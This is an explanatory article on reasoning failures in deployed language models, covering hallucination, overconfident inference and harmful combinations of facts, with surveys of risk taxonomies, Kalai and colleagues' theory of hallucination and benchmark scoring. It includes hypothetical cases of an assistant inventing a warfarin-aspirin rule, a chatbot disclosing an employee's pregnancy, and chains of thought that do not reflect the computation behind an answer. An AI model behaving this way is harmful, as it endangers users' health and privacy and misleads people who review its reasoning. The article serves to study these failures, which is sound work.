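# Reasoning failures in deployed language models: hallucination, overconfident inference and harmful combinations of facts

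## How a deployed language model reasons and how its errors cause harm

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies deploy these models as chat assistants, search and writing tools, and agents that carry out tasks in other software. Users ask them about medicines, contracts and refunds, and many of these questions require the model to reason, which means drawing a conclusion from what the user wrote and what the model learned in training. A reasoning failure is an error in this process, whether or not the final answer is wrong.

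Three kinds of reasoning failure account for much of the harm that can arise in ordinary use of language models. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false, invented or unsupported by the material the model had. An overconfident inference is a conclusion stated with more certainty than the evidence supports. A harmful combination is an output that joins several facts, each harmless alone, in a way that causes harm. All three can occur without an attacker or a user with bad intentions.

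### Predicting one token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model continuing the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to the rest. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response. No step in this loop looks up or checks facts. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model produces "Charles" because that is a probable continuation of the question, and then "Darwin" because that is a probable continuation of "Charles".

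The choice of token usually involves chance, which is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. The network gives each candidate token a score u, and the token's probability is exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all candidates, where τ is the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four candidates, the top token has a probability of 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable without making them more accurate, since a model whose most probable continuation is false will then produce it nearly every time.

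The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (weights) after each miss. Instruction tuning continues this next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, the model gets pairs of responses, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more probable. The response marked as better can still be false. One preferred answer in a widely used dataset asserts that all bottled processed foods in the US are called smoothies. It was preferred only because the alternative was a flat "yes" to the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie. The fourth stage trains models on problems with checkable answers and produces what the industry now calls reasoning models.

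A deployed model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so anything specific to a user has to reach it through the context, which is all the text the model is given. The context consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents, and results from other software. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* puts the limit for its current Claude models at a million tokens. It also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills up, and that chat interfaces may drop the oldest messages to make room. A fact the user mentioned two hours ago may therefore have little effect on the answer even if it is still in the context, or it may have been dropped.

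### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down. At first, users had to include worked examples in their prompts to get these steps. Reasoning models produce them by default, usually after reinforcement learning training, in which the model generates attempts and a reward makes the successful ones more likely.

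In a typical training problem, Herman puts out half a cup of birdseed every morning and half a cup every afternoon, and the model has to work out how much he needs for December, January and February. Its chain of thought adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, then multiplies by one cup a day to get 90 cups. A program can check this answer without a human judge, which makes this kind of training practical at scale. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final number, so the model can be rewarded even when the steps before it are wrong or irrelevant.

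*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how the extra training changes a model. Reasoning models split problems into parts, check intermediate results and backtrack more than the models they were trained from. The amount of computation per token seems to stay about the same, so the gains come from writing more tokens. Researchers still disagree about whether the training adds abilities or mostly brings out ones the earlier model already had.

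The line between reasoning models and ordinary ones has blurred. OpenAI lets developers set the reasoning effort of its GPT-5.6 models anywhere from "none" to "max", so the same model can answer with a long chain of thought or without one. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, lists several with publicly downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, that reason unless the developer turns reasoning off. Developers cannot turn it off in Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the model determines when and how much to think, and developers control only the depth. The person relying on the answer does not always see the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, notes that the company's programming interface hides reasoning tokens, although they still take up room in the context.

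### Retrieval and tools

A model's weights hold nothing about events after its training, and they hold rare facts unreliably. Developers make up for this with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the context. They also give models tools. To use a tool, the model generates a command, such as a search query or a sum for a calculator. A separate program then executes the command and adds the result to the context as text. A model that acts through such commands is an agent.

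Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a run in which a model is asked what else besides the Apple Remote can control the program the remote was designed for. The model writes that it should look up the remote, and the search returns a passage naming a media program called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no page with that title and returns a list of similar ones. The model picks "Front Row (software)", finds that the keyboard's function keys also control the program, and gives that answer.

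Retrieval and tools can replace a vague association with an actual source, which helps a good deal with hallucination. But the search can return the wrong page, the page can contain errors, or the model can draw a conclusion that the page doesn't support. If the model above had settled on *Front Row Motorsports*, another title on that list, every later step would have started from a page about something else.

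### One question, three failures

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have a headache, have aspirin in the house and take warfarin, a medicine that makes blood clot less easily. The assistant replies that this is a tension headache, that aspirin is safe with warfarin if taken four hours apart, and that the user should take two aspirin now.

The four-hour rule is a hallucination. *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, from Britain's National Health Service, tells patients not to take aspirin or ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed to it, and allows no other exception, whatever the timing. The invented rule is dangerous partly because it resembles real advice. Many medicines come with instructions about spacing doses, and a sentence of that form is a likely continuation in a conversation about two drugs.

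"This is a tension headache" is an overconfident inference, even if the diagnosis turns out to be right. The model had only the word "headache" to go on, with no information about how suddenly the pain began, how bad it was, or whether the user's sight or speech had changed. Those details matter a great deal for someone on warfarin. The NHS's *Side effects of warfarin* explains that the drug can, very rarely, lead to bleeding in the brain, and tells patients to call 999, the emergency number, if they get a sudden and severe headache. The US prescribing label, as DrugCentral reproduces it, also mentions headache in its passage on signs of bleeding. A careful pharmacist would have asked a question or two first, but Jurafsky and Martin cite research showing that language models tend to avoid clarifying questions and so make wrong assumptions about what users want.

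The advice to take the tablets is a harmful combination of facts because the user also takes warfarin. Aspirin relieves headaches, the user has a headache, and aspirin is at hand. Each of these facts is true and harmless, and for most people they add up to sensible advice. *Can I take 150 and Warfarin together?* (2026), a guide from the British health information site Patient, explains that warfarin interferes with the blood's clotting factors, aspirin stops blood cells called platelets from sticking together, and the two effects add up. Aspirin can also irritate the stomach lining and make it more likely to bleed.

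These failures can occur separately, and fixing one may not fix the others. A fact-checker that compared each sentence with a medical reference would catch the four-hour rule, and softer wording ("this may be a tension headache") would fix the diagnosis. The assistant could still write that aspirin usually relieves headaches and that the user might try some. That answer would be neither false nor overconfident, but it could put the user in hospital. A better reply would advise against aspirin, ask whether the pain was sudden or severe, and, if it wasn't, mention paracetamol, which the NHS considers safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain. Taking more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours for longer than a few days may also slow clotting.

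### Good chains with bad answers, and the reverse

It is tempting to treat the chain of thought as the place where reasoning failures show up and the answer as the place where they do damage. The two don't line up so neatly. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, a study of models compressed to run on cheaper hardware, has names for two of the mismatches. "Premise hijacking" in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) means that the model accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it. "Hollow convergence" means a correct answer whose reasoning is incomplete, skipped or impossible to verify. (The labels came from another language model acting as judge, so any counts based on them carry that model's errors as well.)

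In the warfarin case, suppose the model starts from the four-hour rule, notes that the user took warfarin at breakfast and that it is now evening, and concludes that aspirin is safe. Each step follows from the one before, but the conclusion is dangerous. Reasoning can also lead to harm without containing any error. If the user never mentions warfarin, recommending aspirin for a headache may be reasonable given the information available, but it can still harm the user because the model doesn't know about the warfarin.

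Conversely, a model might give the right advice for the wrong reason. It might conclude that a user should avoid aspirin because it causes headaches, when the real reason is the risk of bleeding. This advice does the user no harm until they ask about ibuprofen. The risk of bleeding rules out ibuprofen as well, but the model's mistaken reason gives it no grounds for caution.

Experiments suggest that a model's answer does not always depend on the reasoning it writes out. Hu and colleagues report studies on artificial tasks in which models gave correct answers after invalid or irrelevant chains of reasoning, and in which training on deliberately corrupted chains did little damage to performance. They also describe models whose final answer contradicts the chain, or whose chain omits a cue that was shown to change the answer. Artificial tasks may exaggerate the effect. Still, a reviewer who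 reads a sensible chain cannot assume the answer is right, and a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps were sound.

One correct answer from a model is not good evidence that its next answer will be correct. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes tasks on which a model plainly fails from tasks on which it seems to succeed but small changes to the question expose errors. For example, an assistant might warn about aspirin when the user writes "warfarin" but not when the user writes "my blood thinner". A test that used only the first wording would miss this error.

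### From an error to a harm

Most errors hurt nobody. An error causes harm only if a person or a program acts on it, nobody catches it in time, and the action has a bad consequence. The user in the warfarin case might remember a pharmacist's warning and ignore the assistant, or might take the aspirin and be fine, since the combination raises the risk of bleeding but doesn't make it certain.

A rough calculation shows how these conditions work together. All the figures in it are invented.

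- An assistant gives 1,000,000 answers a day, and 1% of them are wrong: 10,000 wrong answers.
- Users act on 10% of the wrong answers without anyone noticing the error: 1,000 cases.
- In 1% of those cases the consequence is serious: 10 serious harms a day.

Since the rates multiply, halving any one halves the number of harms. A developer can work on the error rate, a hospital can have a pharmacist review the advice, and a company can keep the assistant away from questions where mistakes could cause serious harm. If each halves its rate, 10 harms a day become 1.25.

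The multiplication doesn't account for differences in how easy errors are to spot. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 wrong answers are obvious blunders, which users act on 2% of the time, and that the other 1,000 are fluent and plausible, like the invented four-hour rule, and users act on 82% of them. Users then act on 180 obvious errors and 820 plausible ones, the same total of 1,000 as before. If the developer replaced every obvious blunder with a correct answer, the error rate would drop by 90%, from 1% to 0.1%, but serious harms would drop only from 10 a day to 8.2.

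Refusing to answer can also lead to harm. A user with a headache who asks about aspirin and gets no reply may take the aspirin they already have because nobody warned them not to.

Agents most affect the second rate, the share of wrong answers that are acted on. A person who reads an answer can hesitate before acting on it, whereas a program that receives a command generally executes it. If software carried out all 10,000 wrong answers a day without review, and 1% again had serious consequences, there would be 100 serious cases a day.

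## Published lists of reasoning risks

The calculation above started from an invented error rate of 1%. A real rate would depend on what counts as an error, and the published lists of risks differ on this. Some cover harms to people, some false statements, and others bad steps in a chain of thought, so the same answer can be a clear failure under one list and fall outside another.

### Lists of harms

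*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company DeepMind, was one of the earliest broad catalogues of language model risks. It sorted 21 risks into six areas, ranging from discrimination to environmental costs. Two areas bear on reasoning. "Misinformation harms" come from false or misleading information, including bad medical and legal advice. "Information hazards" come from true information, so they can occur without any error by the model. For example, revealing a trade secret can damage a business, and someone who learns of a severe illness without support may suffer more than necessary.

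Within information hazards, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind separated leaking from inferring in 2021. A model leaks when it reproduces private details from its training data, and infers when it works out something private from other information, such as a user's religion or income from the way they write. The person affected may see no difference, but the remedies differ. Developers can reduce leaks by removing private details from the training data, but to prevent inference they may have to stop the model from drawing certain kinds of conclusion. Weidinger and colleagues classed leaking as an observed risk and the inference of private information as an anticipated one, and their entry on inference is an early description of a harmful combination of facts.

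Three years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a list of 12 risks from generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the word "confabulation" for what most people call hallucination and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The term also covers outputs that depart from the prompt or contradict something the model wrote earlier.

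This definition covers only content that is both confident and false. In the warfarin case, the invented four-hour rule is a confabulation, but the diagnosis of a tension headache is one only if it turns out to be wrong. NIST lists harmful combinations of facts separately, under data privacy. It warns that a model "stitching together information from disparate sources" may correctly infer sensitive facts that were neither in its training data nor disclosed by the user. Such inferences can also hurt people when they are wrong.

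Neither list measures how often its risks occur. NIST says the scale and impact of confabulation are difficult to estimate because the effects depend so much on where people use the output.

### Kinds of hallucination

Researchers classify hallucinations in two main ways. The first is by what the output conflicts with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts material in the context, while an extrinsic one conflicts with the training data or the world. The second is by which standard the output fails, factuality (being true) or faithfulness (sticking to the material the model was given).

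Suppose an assistant summarises a clinic letter that gives a patient's daily warfarin dose as 3 mg. If the summary gives 5 mg, that is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the letter. If the summary adds that warfarin is an antibiotic, that is an extrinsic hallucination, because the statement is false but the letter doesn't explain what warfarin is.

When a source is wrong, a summary can be faithful to it without being factual. Suppose a typing error in a medical letter turns 3 mg into 30 mg. An assistant that copies the 30 mg is faithful to the letter but gives the wrong dose. If it silently writes 3 mg instead, the dose is correct but the summary no longer matches the letter. A doctor would want to be told about the suspicious number, and neither summary does that. A test of faithfulness alone would pass the copied dose, so a company's report that its retrieval system rarely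 hallucinates may not rule out this kind of error.

"Faithfulness" has a second meaning in research on chains of thought, where it refers to whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) group this kind of faithfulness with hallucination under "truthfulness", one of their five dimensions of trustworthiness. The other four are safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. They also point out that hallucinations from reasoning models can be harder to catch because the surrounding text is better structured and more persuasive.

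None of these divisions is based on how certain the model sounded. "The dose is 5 mg" and "the dose may be 5 mg, but please check the letter" contain the same intrinsic error, though a reader is much more likely to act on the first.

### Nine errors in a chain of thought

A different kind of list covers the steps a model writes before its answer. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term "reasoning safety" for chains of reasoning that stay on the task, draw valid inferences and neither run out of control nor stop too soon. They developed the list for a monitor that reads a chain as the model produces it.

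The first version, from March 2026, has nine types of error in three groups: understanding the problem, carrying out the reasoning, and keeping the process on course. The examples below use the same invented problem. A clinic gives 40 vaccinations on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. If five of the total go to staff, how many go to patients? The right answer is 55.

- Misinterpretation: the model reads "half as many" as "half as many again" and puts Tuesday at 60.
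- Missing constraints: it adds 40 and 20 and forgets to subtract the five staff.
- Symbol mapping error: it writes M for Monday and T for Tuesday, then sets M = T/2 instead of T = M/2.
- Logical fallacy: it argues that since five staff had vaccinations over the two days, five must have had them on each day.
- Calculation error: it adds 40 and 20 and gets 70.
- Inconsistency: it works out 20 for Tuesday and uses 25 two steps later.
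- Reasoning loop: it checks that half of 40 is 20, checks again, and never moves on.
- Goal deviation: it starts describing how vaccines are made and doesn't come back to the question.
- Premature conclusion: it writes "55" with no working.

The last example counts as an error even though the answer is right.

To find out how often each type occurs without an attacker, Wang and colleagues annotated errors in 1,000 reasoning chains from OmniMath, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Logical fallacies made up 34.6% of the errors, calculation errors 25.2%, misinterpretation 13.0%, symbol mapping errors 11.4% and missing constraints 10.8%. Loops, goal deviation and premature conclusions together made up at most 1.7%. By subtraction, inconsistency accounted for between 3.3% and 5%.

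The first group therefore accounts for 35.2% of the errors. In these errors the model misunderstood the problem, so better logic or a calculator would not have been enough to fix them.

A revision dated 30 November 2026 lists six types and no longer treats missing constraints, symbol mapping errors and inconsistency separately. It also uses different reasoning chains. Of 1,000 chains about the inputs and outputs of computer programs, 560 contained an error, as did 509 of 600 chains from the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. Three PhD students marked the first error in each chain and assigned it a type. Their agreement was 0.89 on the position of the error and 0.86 on its type, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

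Logical fallacies and calculation errors were again the most common, and errors in the third group were again uncommon. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the BIG-Bench Mistake chains came from logical deduction puzzles and multistep arithmetic, where bad logic and bad arithmetic are the obvious errors to expect. Annotators never chose "other error type", which shows that six types are enough for tasks like these, but not that they are enough for a conversation about medicines. Annotators also marked only the first error in each chain, so later errors went uncounted, including any that would have done more damage.

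### What mathematics problems leave out

A competition problem, unlike the question about the headache, normally contains everything needed to answer it, so a mathematics sample can't show how often models fail to ask for missing information. It also provides little evidence about invented facts, since a solver rarely has to recall a court case or a drug interaction. The shares don't measure severity either, because wrong answers to competition problems harm nobody. A type that makes up 1% of errors in mathematics could cause most of the harm in a hospital.

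*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what is missing, using a broader sample of about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The datasets included medicine, tables, programming and software tool use. For each failure, a language model listed what a correct answer needed, compared the actual answer with that list and described the first major error. It then sorted the descriptions into 17 categories.

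Logical reasoning errors were the most common and computation errors the third most common, so the mathematics sample was a fair guide to those two. The second most common type was "missing required element", which covers answers that leave out part of what the user asked for or ignore an instruction or a detail. The nearest type in the mathematics sample, missing constraints, ranked only fifth. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues illustrate the danger of missing a detail with a medical example, in which a set of symptoms may usually point to one diagnosis while a small detail points to a completely different one. Factual errors ranked eleventh, errors in using tools twelfth and unjustified refusals fourteenth.

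These ranks depend on the mix of datasets and on the judgement of the model that did the sorting. More importantly, the sample contains only answers that a benchmark had marked wrong. It therefore excludes a diagnosis that a model guessed with complete confidence and happened to get right, as well as correct answers that harm someone.

### Surveys of reasoning failures

Two surveys published in 2026 organise existing research instead of counting new errors. Song and colleagues propose a grid with two axes, the type of reasoning and the type of failure. The types of reasoning are informal (everyday and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) and embodied (reasoning about the physical world). Fundamental failures come from how models are built and trained, and affect many tasks. Application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain. Robustness failures, described earlier,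 are errors that small changes to a question expose.

The formal and fundamental cell includes the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" may fail to infer that B is A. Anchoring, the tendency to give early information too much weight, is informal. Song and colleagues call it fundamental but also describe it as a source of robustness problems, so the columns overlap. An assistant affected by anchoring might settle on a diagnosis of tension headache after the user's first message, then give too little weight to the user's later report that the pain began suddenly. That would be an overconfident inference, although the survey doesn't use the term.

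The entry on compositional reasoning is the most relevant to harmful combinations. It describes models that can handle pieces of knowledge separately but fail to combine them. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to combine just two facts from different documents, and did worse as the number of steps grew or irrelevant material was added. A model with this weakness might recommend aspirin to a user it has been told takes warfarin, even if it can correctly state that aspirin affects bleeding. Much of the research in the survey used models such as GPT-4 and o1-mini, which are now well behind the best, so the survey is a better guide to which kinds of failure exist than to how common they are today.

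Hu and colleagues limit themselves to reasoning models and describe four failures:

- hallucination;
- a chain of thought that does not reflect the computation behind the answer;
- overthinking, where redundant steps waste effort and can make the answer worse;
- unsafe behaviour.

The four categories can overlap in a single response. If the chain concludes that aspirin is dangerous but the answer recommends it, Hu and colleagues' survey calls this "think–answer mismatch" and lists it under both hallucination and unfaithful chains. Overconfidence appears only as a pattern within hallucination, which again makes it hard to count a confident conclusion that is true but unsupported. The section on unsafe behaviour mostly covers whether models refuse harmful requests, so it includes little about ordinary requests, such as how to treat a headache.

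### How the lists map onto the three failures

The table shows where the three failures defined at the start would fall in each list. The placements involve some judgement because none of the lists uses exactly these categories.

| List | Hallucination | Overconfident inference | Harmful combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Misinformation harms | No separate entry | Information hazards: private or sensitive facts correctly inferred |
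| NIST | Confabulation | Confabulation, but only if the content is false | Data privacy: inferences from scattered sources |
| Wang, Yu and colleagues | Truthfulness | No separate dimension | Privacy, for inferences about people |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues, March version | No separate type | Logical fallacy or premature conclusion | Missing constraints, if the model overlooks a stated danger |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Factual error | Incomplete reasoning, if the answer is wrong | Missing required element, if the model omits a needed warning |
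| Song and colleagues | Part of the general definition, which includes factual correctness | Cognitive biases such as anchoring | Compositional reasoning, if the model fails to join the facts |
| Hu and colleagues | Hallucination | A pattern within hallucination | Unsafe behaviour, mainly for harmful requests |

Hallucination has a fairly clear place on most of the lists. Overconfident inference usually falls under another category, and on several lists it would count only when the conclusion is false. A model can therefore have a low error rate by one of those lists and still regularly overstate its evidence.

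The last column mixes two problems. In the first, the model fails to connect facts that together signal a danger, as in the warfarin case. Lists of reasoning errors can cover this failure, at least when the facts are in the context. In the second, the model connects the facts correctly, and the result causes harm. Only the lists with a privacy entry clearly cover this, and only when the harm is to someone's privacy.

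### Reasoning safety and content safety

Content safety concerns what an output contains, such as instructions for fraud or encouragement of violence, while reasoning safety concerns how the model reached that output. A model that adds 40 and 20 and gets 70 has reasoned badly without producing anything offensive. A model can also reason correctly and produce something harmful, such as a workable plan for fraud. Wang, Zhou and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of reasoning safety and leave them to content safety.

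That boundary is reasonable for a tool that checks logic, and it works in the fraud example because content filters screen for fraud. It works less well when the harm comes from combining ordinary facts.

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to write a cheerful staff newsletter from the team's shared calendar and messages. One employee has a regular appointment at a women's clinic, has asked for alcohol-free drinks at the party and has booked several months of leave from March. The assistant correctly infers that the employee is pregnant and congratulates them in the newsletter, but the employee had told nobody. A check for reasoning errors would probably miss this disclosure because the evidence supported the conclusion, and a filter for violence, fraud or abuse would miss it because the newsletter contains none of these.

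The aspirin advice can also go undetected. If the user's message about warfarin is still in the context and the model ignores it, a reviewer can record a missing constraint. But if the software has dropped the message, the chain of reasoning may contain no error, and a content filter would not normally block "take two aspirin".

*HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset for detecting harmful behaviour in chains of thought, partly connects the two kinds of list. Its 16 labels describe the role that each sentence in a chain plays on the way to a harmful output, whereas existing safety taxonomies typically sort outputs by topic or into safe and unsafe. The labels fall into harmful, safety-preserving and neutral groups. "Constraint reframing", for instance, means presenting a request as permissible so that a safety rule no longer seems to apply. "Performative safety" means adding a warning while still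 supplying the harmful content.

A reviewer could use these labels to find the sentence where a model's reasoning shifted from refusing to complying. The labels are less suited to the newsletter, because the manager's request was harmless and the assistant had no reason to refuse it. The error was publishing the inference about the employee's pregnancy, and a reviewer would recognize the mistake only if they knew the employee had kept the pregnancy private.

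## Why language models state falsehoods

Hallucination appears most clearly on the published lists and has the most developed theory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining produces models that state some falsehoods even if all their training data is true. The tests developers use afterwards then give more credit for a lucky guess than for "I don't know".

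"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a birthday as its running example. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with downloadable weights, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

### From judging statements to generating them

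The argument starts with a task that looks easier than writing, which is to read a finished statement and judge whether it is valid. Any language model can do this job after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The test set is half real training text and half wrong statements picked at random. If m is the share of the test set that the judge gets wrong, then

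error rate of the model ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the cutoff. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that is above the cutoff and the share of training text that is.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of error separately. If the judge accepts a wrong statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The model's total chance of generating such statements is therefore at least the judge's error rate on the wrong half of the test. If the judge rejects valid text, the model gives that text a probability at or below the 1/|E| cutoff. A calibrated model generates statements in this range about as often as they occur in real text. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are only |V| of them and each has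 a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest comes from errors. Adding the two contributions gives the inequality, with a factor of 2 because each half of the test counts for only half of m.

Suppose a model knows nothing about one person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes m exactly one half. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

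Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model put too much or too little probability above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions of the training text, and training optimizes for such improvements. A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. One that always writes "I don't know" never makes an error, and neither does a program that looks up a fixed set of answers, does sums on a calculator and declines to answer anything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their result applies to base models, which have only been pretrained.

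### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to judge it well and m is small. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a name, because no pattern links the two. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to a quantity that one can, in principle, count in the training data.

Suppose the training data mention birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two people with short obituaries once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the "singleton rate" is 20%. The model has seen those two birthdays, but the rate helps predict its errors on others because, by an estimator due to Alan Turing, the share of a sample that occurs exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. About a fifth of later birthday questions will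 therefore concern people whose birthdays the model never encountered, and a calibrated base model that answers them has to guess.

With N training examples, a singleton rate of s and |E| wrong answers to each question, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The corrections matter more for smaller samples. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million examples and at least 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such facts.

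Language models state falsehoods for reasons other than a fact's rarity. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Base models also repeat falsehoods in their training data. Other falsehoods come from questions unlike anything in training, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead.

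### Assumptions and objections

The general inequality assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the set of plausible statements is finite and that each statement is either valid or wrong. The version for rare facts also assumes that the correct answer to each question is random and independent of all the others, that each fact has only one wording, and that training questions come from the same distribution as the questions users ask later. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that many of these assumptions are unrealistic and expect that relaxing them would raise the error rate. That is plausible for errors in the training data and varied wording, but they don't prove it.

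Of these assumptions, independence between facts fits medicine least well. The danger of taking aspirin with warfarin, unlike a birthday, follows from other facts. A model that has learned how both drugs affect bleeding could infer the danger without having read the warning, and could extend the inference to ibuprofen. Accuracy on such structured facts depends mainly on how well the model has learned the pattern, so the singleton rate is not very informative.

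Another objection is that the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which the newer paper extends, treats anything the source of the training documents could contain as a fact, whether or not it is true. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that under this definition a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it generates statements that are absent from Wikipedia. Stating a true discovery that Wikipedia lacks would therefore count as a hallucination, but repeating a vandalised article would not. The 2025 version partly avoids this problem because the analyst decides which statements are errors. However, it still requires every training document to be valid, so it cannot represent a model that learned a falsehood from its sources.

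The framework also gives all errors the same weight, whether the model gets a birthday or a dose wrong. It defines errors using only the question and the response, so if a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, an answer about mobiles does not count as an error.

The theorem covers only base models. This is its biggest limitation for anyone using these products, because companies deploy models that have had further training. That training could teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess, and the theorem doesn't explain why it hasn't fully done so.

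### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, on average it scores 73 and states 27 falsehoods.

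Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A developer who picks the model version that scores best on such tests will tend to pick one that guesses. They argue that adding a few special hallucination tests won't help much while the main rankings keep rewarding guesses. Search doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

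Their proposed remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, tied to a confidence threshold t that the question itself states. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score for answering is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms cancel, leaving p > t, so a model should answer exactly when its confidence p exceeds the stated threshold t.

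At a threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 60% confidence should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold. That penalty corresponds to t = 2/3 and would make it worthwhile to answer at 70% confidence, despite an instruction to answer only above 75%. Setting t to 0 restores ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

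Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in the past, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions. First, the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. The same model can then do well at every threshold, whereas developers could argue endlessly over the right trade-off if the penalty were unstated. Second, the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on should adopt the rule.

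The evidence that scoring causes hallucination is weaker than the accompanying mathematics. Right-or-wrong grading certainly rewards guessing, but the paper does not establish how much of the hallucination in deployed models comes from that reward. It surveys grading rules but reports no experiment that changes the rule and retrains a model.

### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* what happens inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it answers a question or declines to. They broke the network's activity into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable idea, and traced which features strengthen or suppress others.

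"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features was active whenever a user asked the assistant a question, and features that respond to familiar people and things suppressed it. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name, the "can't answer" features were suppressed, and it answered basketball. Asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it said it didn't know. When the researchers artificially turned on the features for known answers, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

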